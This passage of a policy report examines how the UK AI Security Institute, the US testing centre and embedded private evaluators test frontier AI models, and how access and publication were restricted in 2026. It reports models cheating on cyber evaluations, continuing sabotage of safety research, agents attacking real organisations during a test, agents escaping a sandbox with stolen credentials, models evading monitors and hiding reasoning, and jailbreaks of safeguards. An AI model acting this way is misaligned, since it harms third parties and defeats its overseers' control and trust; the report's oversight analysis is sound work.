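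The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its tests with Inspect, software that it made open source in spring 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks and a way of marking them. Inspect gives each task to the model, lets it use tools such as a command line if needed, passes the answer to the marker (often another AI model with written instructions) and records the whole exchange. The same code works with different companies' models, so the tester can give them all the same tasks. AISI published dozens of ready-made tests for Inspect in November 2024. In June 2026 it added a playbook for organisations that want to build a similar testing platform, in its words "building their own AISI".

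Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, already use Inspect. Open software lets critics examine the method, but if most testers rely on one tool, they may share its mistakes.

Even careful tests can give misleading results. The AI Security Institute found that raising the usual limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured ability and how fast the best models seem to be improving. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score may therefore be too low because the agent had too little computing, or too high because nobody noticed a shortcut, so testers have to read the records of what the models did as well as the scores.

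When testers find a fault, they report it to the developer, which can change the product and let them test it again. The results also go to other parts of government. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with AISI.

The public learns much less than government and AI companies do. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said that the institute had until then mainly shared results within government and with AI companies. AISI decides what to put on its website and developers decide what to put in their system cards, but neither has a general duty to publish a full account. Even SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their outside evaluators' reports.

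### The joint tests of 2024

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share access to them. They published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

Both models were tested before deployment, but the results came out four weeks after Anthropic released its model and about two weeks after OpenAI released its own. The developers could have acted on the findings before launch, but customers had to choose without them. The tests are good evidence that competing companies will give two governments access to unreleased models, but weaker evidence that testing changes a product.

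### Faults that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed in 2025

Evidence of changes came on 12 September 2025, when both companies described faults that the institutes had found.

In July, the American centre, then called CAISI, had tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Its staff had early access, which helped them understand the design, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that, in certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

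CAISI's staff at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way, but they changed their minds after further analysis. A team with a tighter deadline might have dismissed the flaws as harmless.

AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous content. According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Defeating all of them at once then required sophisticated techniques and triggered so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded.

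Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both institutes' tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The testers found weaknesses before and after Anthropic deployed the classifiers. The company patched some of these, but after one discovery it rebuilt the safeguard's architecture because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones. It was still using another finding to make improvements when it published its account.

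The testers had help that an ordinary attacker wouldn't get.

| Help for the testers | OpenAI, for AISI's biology tests | Anthropic, for both institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Models without protections | Versions with certain guardrails removed | A range from unprotected to fully protected |
| Safeguards still in development | Prototypes | Prototypes |
| Internal rules | Guidance on biological misuse | Detailed content policies, including specific prohibited requests |
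| Signals from the safeguards | The written reasoning of its safety monitors | Classifier scores in real time |
| Past problems | Not mentioned | Documented vulnerabilities and reports on safeguards |
| Account bans | Switched off for testing | Not mentioned |

OpenAI points out that some of the failures would have been much harder for malicious users to find without this access. So a dozen reports don't mean a dozen attacks were about to happen. The access does speed up testing, and developers would rather a government found an obscure weakness before a criminal did.

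The companies wrote these accounts themselves and chose which faults to include, but both institutes endorsed them. NIST credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements", AISI said it was pleased that the companies had shared their insights, and both sent readers to the companies' websites for details. It is very unlikely that the companies invented faults in their own products and that two governments went along with it. How well the repairs worked is less certain, because outsiders have no independent before-and-after measurements.

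AISI has found more vulnerabilities than these examples suggest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the UK science department's annual report for 2025–26, write that AISI's pre-deployment tests have identified "dozens of vulnerabilities". Such a count gives minor and serious weaknesses equal weight, and a rise next year could reflect either worse models or more testing.

### Faults missed and releases stopped

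Readers cannot estimate from either company's account how many faults the testers missed. In principle, the testers could estimate this with a method that biologists use to count fish. In an invented example, AISI finds 12 faults in a safeguard and CAISI, working separately, finds 10, 4 of which AISI also found. CAISI found a third of the faults AISI found, so it probably finds about a third of all faults, and the total is probably about 30. Together the two teams have found 18, so about 12 remain undiscovered.

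The estimate would be too low if both teams find the easy faults and neither can find the obscure ones. It also requires the teams to work independently, and the two institutes often cooperate. Still, the public would learn more from even a rough figure than from a list of successes. A developer could also publish the number of faults both teams found without describing the faults.

It is also unclear whether a government test has ever stopped a release. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August while AISI was still working on their safeguards. Neither company mentions delaying or cancelling a launch because of the institutes, though one may have done so privately. The companies might also have found and fixed the faults without government testing, since OpenAI's other safeguard tests took more than 5,000 hours.

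### Tests that need no permission

When a developer publishes a model's weights, governments can test the model without an agreement with the developer. CAISI downloaded three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tested them on its own servers, and published the results in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

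The US government had a stake in this result, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented it as a reason to rely on American AI. The gap is too wide to dismiss for that reason, and other researchers can download the same weights and run their own tests. But the case shows little about whether testing makes a developer change its behaviour, because CAISI was advising potential users of the models rather than working with a developer to fix problems, as testers did with OpenAI and Anthropic.

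In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American centre jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found it less capable at cyberattacks than the leading closed American models. In a separate comparison, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A stronger safeguard on a closed model may therefore delay attackers by only a few months, until they can download an equally capable model and remove its protections.

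### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first overview of its results, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. AISI had found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, though the level of protection varied between companies.

The safeguards were improving, though. AISI's specialists look for "universal jailbreaks", which work against a model's safety rules in general. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. That much work might discourage a casual user, but a criminal group could easily spend a day on it.

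A report on trends helps ministers judge the industry as a whole. It is less useful for checking whether a particular system card is accurate, because that requires results for a named model.

### What AISI found in 2026

AISI published more results for named models in 2026, many of them about hacking. Some of its tests use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's ranges in May, one in six of ten attempts and the harder one in three of ten.

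A single success shows that a model can do a task, but ten attempts are too few to show how reliably it can, because three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Anthropic had decided that Mythos Preview was too powerful for general release before the May result, so that result can't have been the reason for the decision.

In its alignment tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked at whether models will sabotage research on AI safety. In April it gave models the chance to continue sabotage that had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4% and Claude Opus 4.6 3%. Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised readers to interpret these figures cautiously, partly because its tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour.

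AISI made the most serious finding of the year by accident, while testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5. The model had some safety filters off and access to the open internet, so that AISI could see what a real attacker might achieve. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. Some of the agents had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records this in nine of 43 runs (21%).

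AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of why the model behaved as it did, so readers could compare the tester's account with the developer's, which they could not do in 2025.

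Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation for AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models. In September AISI also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

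AISI wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended. Many developers therefore use one model to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes down as it works, or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked how well this monitoring works in AISI's pre-deployment tests. They concluded that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

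The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved this way would take about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning can't detect a plan that the agent doesn't write down.

AISI also had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped undetected in about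 16% of its runs there (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps.

A newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. Its developer may well act on the result, but customers and legislators can't ask that company for an explanation because AISI hasn't disclosed who made the model.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both acknowledged that their recent models are harder to monitor than earlier ones. Testers and developers agree about the problem, but nobody has fixed it so far, and AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

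### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a good result shows only how it behaves when it thinks somebody is checking. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, 凤凰网科技 reports. Anthropic's measure, which counts only cases in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice, was 43% for the same model, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Cheema complains that the company gave little or no indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made it better or worse. Bad results are less open to this doubt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated, since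 its stated reasons for believing so may be invalid.

### The international network's joint tests

Other governments face the same measurement problems, and the ten-member international network lets their institutes compare methods. In July 2025, AISI reported on a joint exercise in testing AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside companies and civil society groups, just after the network completed its first guidance on best practice (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

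The network focuses more on test methods than on the conduct of any one developer, so its effect on accountability is indirect. A company will find it harder to blame a bad result on an unusual test if institutes in several countries accept the method. Smaller countries can also use tests that they couldn't afford to develop alone.

### AISI's plan for technical best practice

On 22 September 2026, the British prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI followed on 12 October with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices and controls it considers most urgent. The paper argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the methods for managing its risks, and that some dangers now arise during development, before there is a finished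 product to test.

AISI says it wants to work with developers and others to establish practices that could later inform formal standards, not to impose requirements. Auditors need such practices because Illinois's law will hold them to accepted standards that hardly exist yet, and AISI has tested more frontier models than almost anyone else who might write those standards. But practices negotiated with the leading developers may only describe what those companies already do.

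In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models, of independent verification of safety claims, and of a power to stop dangerous activity.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, would also like AISI to become central to private assurance, the business of checking AI systems for paying clients. Inspect could become the industry's standard tool, which would make it cheaper to start an auditing firm. AISI could help set the requirements for firms that check AI in critical national infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify those that met them. Government contracts would give these firms their first work, and certification would help them win private clients.

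The British government has calculated that, if properly supported, the country's AI assurance firms could together bring in almost £20 billion a year by the end of the decade, and it has set up an £11 million fund for new assurance technology. These figures cover AI assurance in general, so they don't show that there will be enough people able to audit a frontier developer.

Public standards would address one weakness of private auditing, that clients can shop around for an undemanding firm. But they wouldn't give certified auditors the right to enter a company that refused them. Ministers would also have to widen AISI's remit, which now centres on security research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see the idea partly as insurance against losing early access to new models. But the same specialists would have to do both jobs, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn AISI against overstretching them.

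## When governments restricted testing or stopped publishing results

AISI lost early access to some new models in September 2026, after the White House asked two American developers to withhold them. Its American counterpart gained access to more companies' models that year, but in June officials told it to stop publishing its findings. These events give some idea of what outsiders lose when a testing body loses its access, its independence or its ability to publish.

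### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct its testing centre, then still called CAISI. He held the post for four days. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted once it realised he had worked there. But a department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had simply decided on someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was starting the job.

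A tester who used to work for a developer has a possible conflict of interest, though Burns could have stayed out of tests of Anthropic's models. The administration was also in open dispute with Anthropic that year over military use of its technology. Outsiders can't tell whether officials acted to prevent a conflict of interest or because of the dispute.

Fall resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would run the centre temporarily and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

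The change in April didn't immediately reduce what the centre could see or publish. In May it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that the companies agreed to supply models with few or no guardrails. NIST had also released the centre's comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with its rivals on nine public benchmarks and an internal one.

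### The pause in public reports

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models, directing the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order (Amrith Ramkumar, "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow").

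Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. They were increasingly worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. CAISI was expected to keep testing and to work with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

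The centre had still not resumed publication five months later, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). At least one result became public in the meantime, the July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, but CAISI had tested that model jointly with AISI.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 30 June. In a letter reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and benchmark designers, and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, as CAISI's work on DeepSeek had done.

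Budd's argument was about research and competition with China, and he didn't mention holding American companies to their promises. This fairly reflected what the centre had been publishing, since it had left OpenAI and Anthropic to describe the flaws it found in 2025. The pause therefore removed a source of independent comparisons, but few direct checks on American developers. It also made it harder for the centre to vouch for a company's account, as NIST had done in 2025.

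The security argument is strong for some findings. A working method of getting a model to write attack code should stay secret at least until the developer has fixed the fault. A score is much less useful to an attacker. Buyers, for example, could learn a lot from CAISI's DeepSeek results, which didn't explain how to break a safeguard.

### A framework that only participants can read

The June order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials finished it by the deadline at the start of August. On 4 August they went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the same day Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials didn't plan to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains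 hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still secret.

The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Outsiders know about the framework mostly from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) says the framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that it does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or the security risk. Companies are expected to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and a mix of officials, rather than a single agency, will review them. The government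 will hold the models in secure facilities and keep detailed access logs. Even the developer's own staff may face limits on using a model during the review. This would be a notable restriction on internal use, which carries risks that tests tied to public release tend to miss.

Models with downloadable weights appear to be exempt from the voluntary US tests, and smaller developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have official approval. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments. If they cover only cybersecurity, a model could pass and still give expert help with a biological weapon.

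People who otherwise agree on little objected to the secrecy. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticised "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Nolan that officials were creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work, "where it can be seen and questioned". Thierer worries about the burden on companies and Trahan about the lack of public oversight, but both need to see the rules to make their case.

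There are good arguments for classifying the benchmarks. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, and publishing a detailed list of dangerous hacking skills might show foreign governments what American agencies can defend against. Neither argument justifies withholding how long a review lasts, which officials conduct it or what happens if they find a problem. Without knowing the threshold, outsiders also can't tell whether a company that skipped the review did anything unusual.

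### Questions from Congress

The Associated Press dates congressional questions about the missing reports to August, though Budd had written in June. Departments can ignore such questions. On 16 October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that his department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) records that she set a deadline of 6 November. Her complaint was about the department's conduct in general. Members of the minority party can't force the department to answer on their own.

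The Commerce Department's revision of its scientific integrity policy on 19 August also worried Democrats. According to a letter to Lutnick from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the new version drops a ban on political interference and commitments not to suppress, delay or alter data. That letter is about the census and economic statistics, but another, released by the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) in October, lists NIST, the testing centre's parent, among the department's bodies whose data the public relies on.

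Neither letter alleges that anyone changed a finding about an AI model. But the revision leaves testers with one less rule to cite if a manager wants to tone down a result.

### The September pact and the move towards the White House

On 29 September, Trump announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the heads of leading technology companies. The companies agreed to keep robust internal controls over their systems and to work with external auditors. The auditors would check that the controls and monitoring work, and that models don't hack into systems their developers did not intend them to access.

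TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators under the agreement and keep the findings private. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and it mentions no penalty. He promised a board to oversee safety but didn't say who would sit on it. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had yet to say how it would monitor compliance.

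Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the pact was meant to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy. An audit can do that only if Americans learn the result. Illinois will require developers to publish a redacted report, whereas a company could comply with the pact without telling anyone what its auditor found. The pact may still make some companies safer, because managers who hire an auditor will learn of their company's failings.

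On 12 October the news site The Information reported that three senior officials from the testing centre, by then renamed CAISSI, would move to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. A Commerce official said Lutnick himself had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre.

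Four weeks later the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, said the centre's staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP they feared officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The centre would benefit from more money. It gets $10 million a year, which is about one-eighth of AISI's budget and roughly a week's revenue for the smallest company that the state laws class as a large developer. With that budget, it can't test many models thoroughly, however independent it is. The hope of influence is also reasonable, since a finding that reaches the president's advisers quickly may lead to action that a report on a website wouldn't.

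But the arrangement depends on who holds which job. On 20 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* that Cairncross had been replaced, less than six weeks after the plan for him to oversee the centre's officials became public. His successor could restore the public reports or restrict them further, and no published rule prevents either.

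### Seventeen days without early access

The dispute over AISI's access became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross then led, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request concerned Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Earlier that month, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that it was working with the US government to widen access to foreign partners.

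Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A government that learns of a new hacking ability first can warn its own power companies and banks before more people get the model. But it is harder to see why AISI, a close partner that had tested models jointly with the American centre, posed much of a risk.

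The White House asked only that American officials test first. But if they use the full 30 days that the framework allows before a release, the British will have no time left to find faults before it.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. The interruption may have been longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the request became known. Developers could again give AISI early access without defying the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and AISI later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. None of the reports explains why the White House dropped the request.

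### What a confidential test can achieve

Secret findings can have large consequences. In June the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls. Officials feared that some prompts would bypass Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic made the models available again after working with the government to strengthen its security. Forlini adds that the government also worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 in July, and that Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model.

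No fine under a state transparency law could have stopped a product so quickly. A confidential test can get a fault fixed, alert the agencies that protect critical infrastructure and give officials grounds to act, without showing attackers how to exploit the fault. People who care only whether the model is safer may be content with that.

Ramkumar, interviewed in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, said the directive was the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company to shut off its models, and that few specifics were available. Without them, outsiders couldn't assess whether the danger justified the shutdown, whether the repair worked, or whether officials would have treated a rival the same way. The last question was a natural one because the administration was already fighting with Anthropic. Secrecy can also prevent a careful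 developer from showing that it was wronged, though it may spare a careless one embarrassment.

### How far the events of 2026 can be generalised

These events show that a government can silence its own testers, and interrupt another country's, without passing a law, but they don't show how often this will happen. Cairncross or his office had a part in the pause in reports, the request about AISI and the plan to move the centre's officials, so the three may reflect one office's preferences more than a general tendency of governments.

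There is also no evidence yet that anyone altered a finding. The critics' fear is reasonable, but readers could probably not detect a softened sentence in a published report, and few reports have been published. We also don't know whether models became more dangerous as a result. Finding out would require comparing the faults found and fixed before and after June, and the centre stopped releasing the information needed to do that. Much of the story relies on anonymous officials who have their own side to argue.

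### Possible remedies

Reformers have suggested giving testers a legal right of access, having several countries test the same models, fixing in advance what a testing body must publish, and protecting its independence by statute. The table applies each proposal to the events of 2026.

| Event | Legal right of access | Testers in several countries | Fixed publication rules | Statutory independence |
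|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns's removal | No help | No help | No help | Would help, if the law limited the grounds for dismissal |
| The pause in CAISI's reports | No help, as it had access | Partial help, as others can publish | Would help | Would probably help |
| The undisclosed framework | No help | Little help | Would help, if the rules covered methods as well as results | Little help, as the White House oversaw it |
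| The request about AISI | Partial help | Partial help | No help | No help |

A Commons committee found in November that AISI had no legal right of access. A British law granting that right would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to decline the White House's request. It would be less effective against a formal American ban. If British law required access and American export controls forbade it, a company would probably obey the American government, which could shut it down at home, and might keep the model out of Britain.

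Having testers in several countries helps most when only one of them stops publishing results. On 4 August, for example, AISI disclosed the incident in its own cyber tests while American officials were briefing companies on a framework they wouldn't publish. But most of the leading closed models come from American companies, so the US government can restrict everyone's access at once. The EU's legal powers over models on its market offer some protection against this.

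Publication rules would address the pause in reports most directly. A law could require the centre to publish, within a month or so of a model's release, which version it tested, what access it had and whether it found serious faults, with the dangerous details in a classified annex. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars and shares the data with the public. Unlike a crash report, an AI test report could help someone cause harm, so an AI law would need an exception for security. Officials could stretch that exception to cover embarrassing findings. Requiring them to publish the number of reports they had withheld, with a short reason for each, would at least draw attention to a long gap in publication.

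Statutory independence could mean a fixed term for the director, a secure budget and a ban on editing findings for political reasons. But a body too independent of the president might lose the influence that supporters of the White House plan hope for. All three federal proposals would create the regulator in a department that has just dropped its own rule against political interference, and the regulator would lack these protections unless Congress added them.

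## What private auditors have found with confidential access

Private evaluators need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, but not a government's. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let small teams of outsiders study internal systems and question staff, on terms they agreed with each team.

### The evaluators and their contracts

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has carried out several of the deepest published reviews, sometimes with help from Redwood Research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them. Miles Brundage runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes frontier AI auditing and studies how to do it.

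Most evaluators get much less access than METR. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access any customer has. Companies often updated a system without letting outsiders examine it again, and evaluators paid little attention to how companies make safety decisions. Some system cards mentioned outside testers without naming them, so readers couldn't ask the testers what they had done.

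Even testers with early access often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and used stolen credentials to enter the site's servers. The problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's controls, such as whether it monitors every model in use, and testers can't check those controls by testing only the finished model.

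OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that in September frontier companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made his pledge on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff will work inside the company as "embedded assessors". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the terms.

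| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | What it will see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring systems, some staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) | Versions saved during that run, records of what the model did, monitoring records |
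| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally, and their written reasoning; selected tests and past results |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the model's internals | Model internals |

All four pilots will look at alignment and monitoring, which fall under one of the four kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover. The pilots mostly leave out the other three: deliberate misuse, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

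Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of a contract. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI pays them nothing but covers the cost of computing, equipment and desks. OpenAI also vets the staff and decides whether to grant their requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

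Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI reads it first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions significantly affected its conclusions. It can't publish any of the pilot's results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders are least able to test. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee.

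Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo considers the right to explain the limits of its work publicly essential to the agreement (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Such an explanation keeps readers from mistaking a restricted review for a thorough one, though they still won't have the missing evidence.

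Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its commitment under the September pact with the White House but has fallen short of Altman's earlier pledge. OpenAI told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

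AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, had already asked that evaluators get full editorial control, direct contact with the board and the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors. Under its terms, companies could redact findings before publication only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Transluce's contract provides the contact with the board but not the full access. Its redaction clause is also broader than the letter would allow, because "other non-public information" could describe almost anything an embedded evaluator learns. Many signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from better terms, but others are academics, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan.

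### Four levels of assurance

An auditor with an office inside the company still takes many things on trust. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels differ in how much the auditor must take on trust when a developer claims, for example, that a monitor watches every AI agent working inside the company.

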